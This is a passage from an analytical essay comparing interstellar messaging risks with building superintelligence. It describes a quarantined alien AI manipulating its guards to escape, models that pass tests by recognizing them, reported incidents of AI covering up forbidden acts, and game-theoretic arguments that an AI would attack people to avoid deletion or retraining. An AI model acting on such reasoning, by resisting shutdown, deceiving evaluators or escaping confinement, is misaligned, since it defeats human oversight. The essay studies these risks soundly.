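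Some leakage may fall without anyone having to give anything up. Digital television puts less of its power into carrier waves, and space agencies are testing lasers, whose beams are so narrow that a planet behind the spacecraft might block them completely. Other technologies could increase leakage, and a ban on deliberate messages alone would not cover them. Billingham and Benford describe plans to transfer power or propel spacecraft with microwave beams that have an effective power of 10¹⁷ watts, about 5,000 times that of Arecibo's radar.

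Opponents of a particular message might also try to mask it by broadcasting a counter-signal, an idea Nielsen attributes to Heath Rezabek, a fellow speaker at a 2013 conference on interstellar travel. The counter-signal might make the message unreadable, but unless it cancelled the message exactly, listeners could still tell that somebody was transmitting.

### What a reply would add

Leakage already reveals a good deal about Earth. Saide, Garrett and Heeralall-Issur (2023), in *Simulation of the Earth's radio leakage from mobile towers*, note that an observer could use individual television and radio signals to work out how fast the planet rotates and where its transmitters are. *Rotational Doppler Cartography of Technosignatures on Unresolved Planets* (2026) simulates how an observer could map those transmitters even if Earth looked like a single point. Sheikh and colleagues add that changes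 in air pollution would show how quickly human industry is developing, though an observer might mistake the changes for deliberate terraforming.

A reply would also show that humans had received a particular signal, recognized it as artificial and decided to answer. The sender would learn something about the quality of our receivers and, if we responded to the content, how much we had understood. Leakage cannot show any of this. Billingham and Benford quote Shostak, who usually defends messaging, as saying it is "unrealistic" to assume that leakage automatically counts as a reply from Earth.

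A reply is also much more likely to be detected. In the earlier example, a message had a one in a thousand chance of detection. A reply goes to a place where somebody is known to have had a transmitter, so if they are still there and listening, the chance may be close to one. The expected benefit or harm of contact would then be almost a thousand times as large.

How much a reply reveals depends on whether the signal was aimed at Earth. If it was, perhaps because the sender had detected transmissions from the Deep Space Network, the sender already knows about us and would learn mainly that we are willing to talk. If the sender was broadcasting to the whole sky, our reply might be how it first learns that we exist. Nielsen suggests that a predator could use a beacon the way a warship uses sonar, sending out a signal and waiting to see what comes back.

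People deciding whether to reply would know more than people sending a message to an unknown listener. They would know where the signal came from and roughly how powerful the transmitter was, and they might be able to read some of the message. A hostile sender could fake friendliness, but even a fake message would provide some information about the sender's abilities. Further study would add little time to an exchange that takes decades or centuries, and existing guidelines already ask for international consultation before anyone replies, which would take time anyway.

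### Could listening be dangerous?

Listening reveals nothing about Earth to anybody else. Billingham and Benford say that it carries "no innate risk", apart from culture shock. But an incoming message could itself be dangerous. Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, point out that a malicious message would be much cheaper than a fleet of warships. The difficulty of interstellar travel makes a physical attack less likely but offers no protection against such a message.

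If a message were a simple black-and-white picture, like the Arecibo message, scientists could print it and study it on paper. It could then do harm only through its meaning, for example if people read that the Sun was about to explode and panicked.

Reading a longer message would probably require a computer, because the message might contain large diagrams or sets of equations, or its sender might have compressed it to save time and power. To unpack a compressed message, people would have to run a program that came with it, which could take billions of steps. The physicist Richard Carrigan therefore proposed that scientists analyse messages on quarantined computers.

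Hippke and Learned argue that quarantining an alien message might fail. They imagine a message that contains a galactic library in the form of an AI that learns human languages and answers questions. A small group runs it on an isolated computer on the Moon, with bombs ready to destroy it. The AI offers a cure for cancer in return for 10 percent more computing power, which seems reasonable, and further trades follow. It might offer a guard a cure for a dying daughter, or claim to be in terrible pain. If news leaked, people might campaign for its release, and a democratic government might find it hard to refuse. Alexey Turchin and Matthew Barnett, who write about catastrophic risks, have also warned about an alien AI arriving by radio.

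Hippke and Learned conclude that if there is any chance of escape in a given period, the AI will eventually get out. This is true only if people keep running it and the chance doesn't shrink towards zero. With a 1 percent chance of escape each year, the total chance is 63 percent over a century but about 5 percent over five years. People who ran the AI briefly and then destroyed it would face a limited risk, though they might find it hard to stop while it was still offering cures.

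Their claim that ordinary software could let in a virus is less convincing. They note that even TeX, a program for typesetting equations, is flexible enough to carry out any computation, so a document written for it could contain malicious code. But a virus has to exploit the details of a particular machine, and a sender many light years away would be unlikely to know how our computers work. The greater danger is that people would deliberately build or run something they didn't understand because it promised large benefits. People could avoid that danger by looking only at the pictures and plain text.

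Nobody can prove that a complicated program is safe, whoever wrote it, but that does not mean people should destroy every complex message. Hippke and Learned say only someone very averse to risk would destroy such a message. They believe the risk is very small and the potential benefit very large, and they "strongly encourage" people to read it. They also advise against including code in our own messages, since the recipients would face the same problem.

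They don't say how small the risk is, and it could be higher than the share of hostile civilizations suggests. A civilization that spread by persuading others to build its machines would have a strong reason to transmit. If one civilization in a hundred did this and sent a hundred times as many messages as each of the others, about half of all messages would be malicious. Nobody has received such a message, but this is weak evidence against the possibility because astronomers have searched so little. Billingham and Benford cite a 2010 comparison that likened the search up to then to 1.6 cups of water out of all the world's oceans.

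People can store a complex message and study the simpler parts first, rather than choosing at once between running it and destroying it. Once a program has escaped, it may be impossible to stop. But storing the message works only if everyone who has it is equally careful. If the signal repeated, anyone with a good enough antenna, perhaps even an amateur, could record it, and the least cautious of them could run the program.

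## Does the argument carry over to building very different minds?

The alien library in Hippke and Learned's story can do harm only because people choose to run it. Several companies are now trying to build something comparable, an AI that far outperforms people at almost everything, called a superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell compares the situation to an imaginary exchange in which a superior alien civilization emails humanity to warn that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and humanity sends an automatic out-of-office reply.

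In 2014 Russell told much the same story in the Independent with Stephen Hawking and two other physicists, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They wrote that if aliens said they would arrive in a few decades, people would probably not just reply that they would leave the lights on, yet "this is more or less what is happening with AI".

The story assumes that the aliens are more powerful than us and that we have done little to prepare, but not that they are hostile. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, said he studies how people can "maintain power, forever, over entities that will eventually become more powerful than us". "Forever" is a demanding standard, since even a 90 percent chance of keeping control for a thousand years would require keeping the risk of losing it to about one in 10,000 a year.

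Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state the most extreme version of the case in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow AI systems more than they design them. A computer adjusts billions of numbers until the system's output scores well, but nobody chooses the goals the system ends up with or can work them out from the numbers. They compare this to evolution, which gave our ancestors a taste for sugar because sugar supplies energy. Their descendants satisfy that taste with sweeteners they invented that supply none. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to depart from its training in a similar way and to use the Earth for purposes that leave no room for us. According to Bostrom, they want a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Their treaty would have no end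 date, although they seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay.

Russell's argument works if a loss of control is merely possible, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares's works only if it is almost certain. The sweetener example shows that a process like training can produce aims that don't match what it selected for, but not that the result is nearly always lethal. Evolution, unlike a developer, also could not inspect its products and correct them along the way.

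### How the two encounters differ

Russell's email leaves out that a superintelligence will come only if somebody builds it. Humanity's position is therefore more like deciding whether to invite a visitor than being warned that one is coming. The table compares building a superintelligence with sending a message on the factors that mattered most in the case for caution about messaging.

| | Sending a powerful message | Building a superintelligence |
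|---|---|---|
| Chance of an encounter | Unknown, and zero if nobody is in range | Close to certain if the project succeeds |
| Who shapes the other mind | Nobody on Earth | Its developers, imperfectly |
| Testing beforehand | Impossible | Possible, at least on weaker versions |
| Distance | Light years | None |
| Reversibility | Nobody can recall the signal | Developers can withdraw a weak system, but perhaps not a strong one |
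| Gains | Unknown, and mostly for people not yet born | Possibly very large, and partly for people alive now |

AI is the more pressing case because an encounter is more likely. In an earlier example, a message had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being detected, which made its expected loss a thousand times smaller. Building a superintelligence would make the encounter certain, so neither the expected loss nor the expected gain would be reduced in this way. People have more control over whether this encounter happens, but only collectively. A company that stops may fall behind its rivals, so proposals to pace AI development depend on several companies agreeing.

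Distance gives us some protection from extraterrestrials and none from an AI. But it also makes extraterrestrials very hard to study, while a developer can question a model, change its training and question it again within days.

Whether people could undo a mistake depends on how capable the AI is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's Claude models, treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. A developer who finds a fault can shut a model down and retrain it. This no longer works if somebody has stolen a copy, or if the model is capable enough to prevent it. Bostrom also points out that AI may arrive through a series of small advances and releases rather than a single launch. That would give people many chances to stop, but no obvious moment to do so.

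The best reason to treat the two cases differently is that developers have some influence over an AI's aims and some means of checking them. Ou's version of the dark forest depends on civilizations being unable to verify each other's intentions. Developers have access to every number inside their models and to the records of how they trained them, so verifying an AI's aims is a research problem, not a physical impossibility. How far this weakens the case for caution depends on how much progress researchers have made on that problem.

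### Is an AI alien at all?

Critics of the comparison with extraterrestrials point out that companies train AI models largely on human writing. The models work in human languages and have absorbed a huge record of what people want, fear and object to, which extraterrestrials would lack. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from this material, and that later training mostly selects among them instead of creating a strange new goal. He is sceptical of theoretical arguments for disaster because, in his experience, it is very hard "to predict AI behavior from first principles".

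In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström quotes that remark and isn't reassured by it. If theory is a poor guide to how AI will behave, the surprises could be good or bad, and Häggström thinks Amodei owes the public a concrete reason to expect good ones. This is a fair reply to anyone who finds unpredictability comforting. But if theory is a poor guide, that is equally a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, whose near certainty relies on this kind of theory.

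A more direct reply to the objection is that humanlike output need not mean humanlike aims, just as an actor can play a murderer without wishing anybody dead. A model may write a considerate letter because it has something like consideration, or because considerate letters scored well in training. These explanations predict different behaviour only when the considerate action is not the one that would score well, and an AI with much more power than present ones might face many such situations for the first time.

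There is recent evidence on each side. Models do much of their reasoning in ordinary language, which people and other programs can read, so they are far less opaque than an alien signal would be. Anthropic also considers it "very unlikely" that the models in its report have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. (Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its makers or users did not intend.) But Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not supposed to take. Lindsey adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

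The incidents are evidence that developers don't fully control what their models do, but not that the models are alien, since covering up a forbidden act is very human behaviour. The growth in reasoning that models don't write down is better evidence that they are alien, because written reasoning is a large part of what made these systems easier to understand than a stranger.

Even a humanlike AI might not be safe. The Spanish on Hispaniola had far more in common with the Taíno than any machine has with us, and they still devastated them. Ordinary ambition or carelessness could be disastrous in a mind much more capable than everyone around it. The objection is therefore a reason to doubt that a superintelligence would have bizarre aims, which weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, but it barely affects Russell's problem of control.

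### What testing can show so far

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in the previous report. Part of its case is that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely". It bases this on the combined evidence from its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, the details of how it trained the current ones, and direct tests of their behaviour. It claims that each of these alone supports no more than "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

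Combining evidence in this way is reasonable if each piece would fail for a different reason. But if models behaved well whenever they recognized a test, the good record of earlier models and the good results of current ones could both be misleading for that same reason, and four pieces of evidence might be worth little more than one.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this case for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.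 Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Their review was relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Because the reviewers had limited access, their agreement that the risk is low should be treated with some care. The limited access does little to undermine their criticisms, since Anthropic had every reason to correct them if it could.

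If METR's reviewers are right, current models are reassuring mostly because their capabilities are limited, and they will become less reassuring as they improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) drew on much more non-public data. It also found that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but that they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

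Still, outsiders can examine these systems in ways they can't examine an extraterrestrial civilization. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Agents are systems that carry out tasks, such as writing and running software, with some independence.

Developers can also monitor a system while people are using it, commonly by having a second AI read its actions and written reasoning and try to stop anything harmful. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*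 (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. So waiting until AI is more capable will not automatically make it better understood.

If a model's words and actions become less informative, researchers can study its internal workings instead, a field called interpretability. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand its models completely by breaking them into parts people can make sense of, but this has proved difficult. In December 2026 Lindsey explained that the team now prioritizes work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had already made.

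Lindsey's team changed course partly because real incidents had created a need for investigators who could work out why a model misbehaved. The change is not an admission that looking inside models has failed. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are improving, and Anthropic already uses some in its monitoring, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. But the change suggests that nobody will soon be able to establish a model's aims by looking inside it.

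Until someone can, people have to infer a system's aims from its behaviour, and a passed test is reassuring only if a dangerous system would probably have failed it. Bostrom's paper on when to launch superintelligence has a simple model of such tests. In it, a new system's chance of causing a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, for an average of 50 percent. The system's chance of failing each test is the same as its chance of causing a catastrophe, so a system with an 80 percent chance of catastrophe fails each test 80 percent of the time.

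On those assumptions, one pass lowers the average chance of catastrophe to about 20 percent, and a second lowers it to about 12 percent, even if nobody has made the system safer. But if systems with a risk of 80 percent or more can recognize a test and always pass it, one pass would leave the average at about 51 percent, slightly higher than before the test. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its assessment, that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

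### What it costs to wait

Delaying AI may do far more harm than delaying a message to extraterrestrials. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day and that a superintelligence might cure disease and ageing. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, and Bostrom replies that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

He first compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If nobody aged, and everyone died at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, they would have about 1,400. With *p* as the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

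(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true if *p* is below about 97 percent. In the break-even formula, this makes *b* 1,360 / 40, or 34, compared with a tenth in the running example of alien contact. Bostrom also calculates the limit for a superintelligence that adds only 20 years to people's lives. In that case *b* is a half and the limit is 33 percent.

Risk aversion lowers these limits, but not to near zero. Someone who weights good outcomes by the square of their probability, like Buchak's cautious student, would still accept a risk of up to 83 percent for the longer lives and 18 percent for the extra 20 years. A defence of extreme caution about AI therefore has to reject some other part of the calculation.

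People could launch later, after making the system safer, so the choice between now and never is the most obvious part of the argument to reject. The table shows how long they should wait under Bostrom's model, depending on the risk today and how fast safety research reduces it.

| Chance of catastrophe if launched today | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
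| 5% | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Delay helps most when research makes steady but unspectacular progress. If research makes no progress, waiting achieves nothing. Under the model, the best choice is then to launch immediately even at a 95 percent risk of disaster, but never to launch at 99 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares put the risk about that high. Their dispute with Bostrom is therefore partly over the facts of how likely disaster is and whether delay would make it less likely.

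In the model, waiting is worthwhile as long as a year's delay reduces the risk by more than the expected loss of life from waiting. If the risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers it by 2 percentage points. But 2.5 percent of people die during that year, and launching at the start would have had an 80 percent chance of saving them, so the expected loss is also 2 percentage points. This is why the optimal delay is only eight months.

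But the model greatly exaggerates how many people die in the near future. It converts 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of one in 40 per year, although most people now alive are young and will die much later. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.78 percent of the population a year. At that rate, a year's delay loses about 0.6 percentage points and still gains 2. The best delay becomes about eleven years instead of eight months, or somewhat less if we account for the ageing of the present population.

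People who care more about the survival of humanity can use the same method if they assume that a successful superintelligence would end the other threats to humanity. The only risk in waiting is then that something else destroys humanity first. The next table again starts with a 20 percent risk from AI that falls by a tenth each year.

| What people count | Yearly cost of waiting | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
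| Lives of people alive now, at the model's death rate | 2.5% | 8 months |
| Lives of people alive now, at today's death rate | 0.78% | about 11 years |
| Survival of humanity, with a 20% risk per century from other causes | 0.22% | about 22 years |
| Survival of humanity, with a 1% risk per century from other causes | 0.01% | about 51 years |

The longest delays are the least reliable, because they assume that research keeps reducing the risk at the same rate for decades. But none of the delays is permanent. With a 20 percent risk per century from other causes, people should launch once the risk from AI has fallen to about 2 percent. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly finds that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. It also warns that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger gambles. This is worrying if such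 people run the companies that decide when to launch.

Bostrom's more detailed models account for when safety research is likely to be most productive. He expects a burst of progress once researchers can experiment on the finished system instead of weaker ones. He therefore advises reaching that stage quickly, then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He argues that a much longer pause might be dangerous because systems just short of that level could already help people make biological weapons or provoke a war.

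This plan depends on people being able to keep a very capable system confined while they study it. Hippke and Learned's story about the library on the Moon illustrates the risk that they might fail. Whether the pause continues also has to depend on what researchers find. Bostrom himself says the value of safety tests depends on whether decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

Häggström mainly objects that Bostrom leaves out too much of what people care about. Häggström cares about future generations, and he finds the focus on people alive today very odd from a philosopher who did so much to make others take the far future seriously. He also doubts that many people would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He rejects the paternalism of launching anyway on the theory that they misunderstand their own interests. Bostrom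 never mentions consent, which Häggström thinks should come from a solid majority of the world's population.

Bostrom does say that he has set aside the interests of future generations, and that other factors would matter to an overall judgment. His 97 percent figure shows where average life expectancy breaks even, not that anyone should take the risk. But Häggström is right that policymakers could easily read it as advice. The average also hides conflicts over when to launch, because, as Bostrom accepts, people who are old, sick or poor would generally benefit from an earlier date than people who are young and comfortable.

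The harm from waiting also depends on whether only a superintelligence could save the people who are dying now. Bostrom considers a case in which ordinary medicine is about to reduce age-related decline by 90 percent. People could then wait 50 years for safer AI with a lower risk of dying in that time than they now face over 10 years. Nobody can count on such a breakthrough, but more limited AI systems might help to bring it about. Anyone who wants both longer lives and a low risk of catastrophe therefore has more reason to support medical research than faster AI development.

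### Building AI to protect us from aliens

The argument for caution can also be used to support developing AI faster. In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Naudé (2023) uses a thought experiment to suggest that this may be a wise precaution against extraterrestrials. If AI on Earth is likely to improve itself rapidly until it far exceeds its makers, the same has probably happened elsewhere, so any advanced civilization we meet will probably be an AI. It might destroy us out of fear, as in the dark forest, or take over our part of the galaxy before we can. Humanity may need its own AI to detect such a civilization and defend itself. Without it, Naudé writes, we may eventually face extinction, while with it we have "at least a small probability of survival".

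Like Korbitz's objection to silence, the argument is that the supposedly safe option carries a danger of its own. It is a reasonable point against banning AI forever, but it gives hardly any reason to hurry. Naudé cites an estimate that we should meet an expanding alien civilization in around 500 million years. If it were equally likely to arrive at any time until then, the chance that it would arrive in a particular century would be one in five million. Spending a century on safety would be worth that risk if it made a catastrophe from our own AI 0.00002 percentage points less likely. Even if the danger from aliens were one in 10,000 per century, a reduction of 0.01 percentage points would be enough.

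An early start might also do little good, because a civilization millions of years ahead of us would still be millions of years ahead if we built a superintelligence in 2030 instead of 2130. And if the dark forest hypothesis is true, a sudden leap in our abilities would frighten nearby civilizations. Naudé thinks it may be wise to keep radio silence and avoid looking like a rapidly expanding civilization, which is hard to reconcile with his advice to pursue the growth we need to spread through the galaxy.

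His case for expecting an attack is weak too. In the game he uses to show that Earth should stay silent, we gain nothing from a friendly reply, so we can only lose by broadcasting. He also admits that people may be projecting human motives onto machines that did not evolve. Alien AIs might prefer to cooperate with others or to avoid them.

Naudé also raises the possibility that every technological civilization eventually builds a superintelligence that destroys it. Our failure to detect other civilizations would then be a warning about our own AI. But an AI that had destroyed its makers could still settle other stars and become visible. This explanation works only if every such AI also shuts down, stays at home or hides. That uniformity is implausible, as critics also say of the dark forest hypothesis.

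## Could fear of a new mind make the encounter go worse?

In Ou's simulations, strong civilizations destroyed weak ones because some might become dangerous. People are now the stronger side in relation to AI. They can be cautious by not building it, but they can also confine or delete an AI they distrust. An AI capable of planning might expect to be confined or deleted and act first.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that existing law makes such a clash likely. An AI is the property of the company that made it, which may retrain or delete it at will. The company has little reason to keep an AI whose goals overlap 40 percent with its own if it could have one with 80 percent overlap. But the AI can't achieve its current goals if the company deletes it or changes them, so it has a reason to resist, whether or not it is conscious or bears anyone ill will.

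Salib and Goldstein focus on AIs of moderate power, which could win or lose a conflict with people. In their model, people and the AI each choose whether to attack or ignore the other. An attack by people could mean shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. An attack by the AI is anything that stops people from pursuing their own goals. Each side would want its victory to be permanent, because a defeated rival could recover and take revenge.

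| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, people 1,000 | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI ignores people** | AI 0, people 5,000 | AI 3,000, people 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same is true for people, so both attack and get 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

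In this conflict, an AI would attack to get the resources people use even if it were certain they would leave it alone, so fear isn't the cause. In a Hobbesian trap, by contrast, trust would be enough to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve, and they accept that other games might fit. For example, if a conflict did so much damage that a successful surprise attack was worth only 2,500, each side would prefer peace as long as it expected peace in return, and fear would be the main danger.

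Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. A ban on deleting AIs might help a little. Suppose companies had to keep their AIs but could still make them work for human purposes, and this gave the AI 1,500 and people 3,500. The AI would do better by obeying than by fighting, which would give it 1,000, and people would do better by using the AI than by leaving it alone, which would give them 3,000. But this works only if there is more than 4,000 to divide. People would also be tempted to withdraw a right that went against their interests, especially if the AI was growing stronger.

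### How trade could change the payoffs

Salib and Goldstein propose giving these AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue anyone who harms them, as corporations can. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce small bargains, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes.

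In the model, each bargain is worth 3 to each side, while a successful attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker. But an attack ends the game, whereas the two sides can bargain repeatedly. After 1,667 bargains, each side has gained 5,001.

Salib and Goldstein don't account for either side valuing future gains less than present ones, and say that doing so would generally just mean more rounds. This is wrong, because even endless trade can be worth less than attacking. If each bargain is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3 / *d*, which is more than 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.06 percent. At 0.1 percent, trading forever is worth 3,000 and attacking is better. A 0.1 percent chance per round that trade ends for some other reason has the same effect. Expected future trade also has to be worth more than attacking in every round, because an AI that had already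 earned 5,000 might be able to keep it and attack anyway.

Even when trade is worth more than a successful attack, each side does best to attack if it expects the other to. Let *c* be the chance that the other side will trade peacefully, and V the total value of trade. Trading is better when

*c* × V > *c* × 5,000 + (1 − *c*) × 1,000

which is true if *c* is above 1,000 / (V − 4,000).

| Bargains each side expects | Value of trade | Confidence needed that the other side won't attack |
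|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 20% |
| 8,000 | 24,000 | 5% |

Salib and Goldstein suggest that trade is also risk-dominant because its payoffs are so much larger, but with their numbers this is true only above 2,000 bargains. At 1,667 bargains, a 1 in 500 chance that the other side will attack is enough to make attacking the better choice. Fear could therefore ruin a relationship that would have benefited both sides, most easily when the benefits were modest.

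This supports their advice to grant the rights early, while people could still dominate AIs and would be giving something up. An AI would then have some evidence of how people treat it when they have a choice. They also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomized experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But this evidence may not apply to AIs, which, unlike the people studied, could copy themselves or become many times more capable within a few years.

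### When the AI no longer needs the bargain

Trade might continue even after AIs were better than people at every job. Salib and Goldstein imagine a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She pays a slower accountant $300 instead, because she can earn $500 in that time. An AI short of computer chips might similarly pay people to look after its servers. But if it was short of energy, which people also need, it would do better to take over the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". Salib and Goldstein accept that the bargain fails for an AI that can win with almost no losses and has no use for human work.

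Mohseni (2026) argues in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that people could lose badly even if the peace held. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that would destroy 20 percent of all resources and give each side an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both should accept any peaceful split that gives each of them more. But suppose the AI had a 99 percent chance of winning and a war would destroy only 1 percent. The AI could expect about 98 percent from fighting, so a peaceful settlement would leave people with about 2 percent at most. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, and for people that could be less than they had before AI existed.

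Mohseni works out when trade can leave both sides better off than they would be without each other, if the AI gives no weight to human welfare. Let *x* be the share of resources that people need to keep their work and institutions going, or to be as well off as before AI, whichever is larger. Let θ be the AI's productivity without any human help, as a fraction of its productivity with it. Both can gain only if

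θ < 1 − *x*

If *x* is 10 percent, trade can benefit both sides until the AI is 90 percent as productive alone as it is with people. So a very capable AI that still depends on people is less of a problem than a weaker one that doesn't.

Once an AI is fully independent, people can keep their 10 percent only if they could destroy more than 10 percent of what it would otherwise produce. Salib and Goldstein suggest a threat of this kind, an emergency system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if AIs attacked. But a threat to destroy a fixed amount matters less as an AI's output grows.

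Mohseni assumes, without proving it, that AI will become independent of people. New tasks for people might keep appearing, in which case AI would still need them. Mohseni also cites Matthew Barnett's reply that an AI that doesn't need people has less reason to harm them. That is reassuring only if the AI doesn't want the land, energy and materials that people use.

### Would rights make AIs more dangerous?

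An AI with property could buy weapons, influence or the means to improve itself. Salib and Goldstein say rights would increase the danger if a moderately powerful AI used them to become so strong that it no longer needed or feared people. In most other cases, they argue, rights would at worst delay a conflict that would have come almost immediately without them. This argument assumes that people and AIs will attack each other if AIs have no rights. If companies could have kept control of such an AI for decades, giving it property might create the danger.

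They would therefore attach duties to the rights. AIs would have to disclose how they used their computing power, and could not improve themselves without human oversight. They would have no general right to privacy or to copy themselves. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses legal entities for AIs called A-corps, adds that courts could confiscate a misbehaving A-corp's assets, and that AIs without a lawful way to get resources would look for less visible ways to get them. These safeguards are sensible as long as courts are stronger than the AIs they regulate, but would do little against an AI that had secretly become stronger.

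*Against Coercion* (2026) would go further and give an AI inalienable ownership of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and of the computing power it needs to exist. Critics fear that AI rights would make it illegal to shut an AI down. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that the law already resolves conflicts between human rights, and could do the same when an AI's rights conflict with people's safety. But legal proceedings are slow, and a dangerous AI might act within minutes. The law could allow an emergency shutdown with a hearing afterwards, but this would be fair to the AI only if the company kept its weights and could restart it.

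### Dealing with an AI and dealing with a star

The conditions for peaceful trade are far better with an AI than with extraterrestrials. Two civilizations 100 light years apart need 200 years for each exchange, so 1,667 exchanges would take about 333,000 years. A company and an AI that made one exchange an hour would finish in ten weeks. They could start with small exchanges and stop if either side cheated. While people remain in charge, there are also courts, which Ou's dark forest excludes.

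Developers can also partly inspect an AI, but it can't inspect them, so it has to judge their promises by what they do and what they let it see.

An AI could also become much more powerful soon after making a bargain, so it can't easily convince people that it will keep the terms. People may then want to act against it while they still can, and an AI that understands this has less reason to trust them. Distant civilizations can keep the peace more easily by leaving each other alone, but a company can't ignore an AI that runs on the company's own computers.

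### Wariness and respect

These models treat a new mind only as an enemy or a trading partner. Carlsmith (2024), in *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, thinks this leaves out too much. He takes seriously the fear that AI would be like a second, more powerful species on Earth, though he calls the argument for it far from airtight, partly because people "get to build the aliens in question". He also wishes people would approach AI with more curiosity and respect, as a possible fellow creature.

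Carlsmith compares two men who sought out wild animals. Craig Foster, a filmmaker, dived every day in a South African kelp forest until an octopus came to trust him. Timothy Treadwell spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska and refused to carry bear spray or put an electric fence around his camp. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. Foster could be gentle at little risk because an octopus posed little danger to him. Carlsmith thinks Treadwell was right to treat the bears as fellow creatures, but the bears didn't share his affection.

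AIs may be harder to read than bears because developers train them to seem human, and because the AIs may have reasons to appear more humanlike, or more capable of suffering, than they are. Carlsmith also warns against the opposite mistake of assuming that an AI must be an empty machine if it might kill people. Enemy soldiers, for example, are dangerous but also have fears and families. Whether an AI is conscious is a separate question from whether it is a threat, and people may have to take both possibilities seriously.

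Carlsmith doesn't explain what to do when respect and safety conflict. They didn't conflict in Treadwell's case, since an electric fence would have protected him with almost no harm to the bears. Confining or deleting an AI might harm it much more, if anything matters to it. Carlsmith's attitude is easiest to follow when a precaution, like the fence, protects people while taking little from the AI.

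### Promises and deals

Keeping a retired model's weights is a precaution of this kind. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of models it uses significantly in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models when it retires them. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

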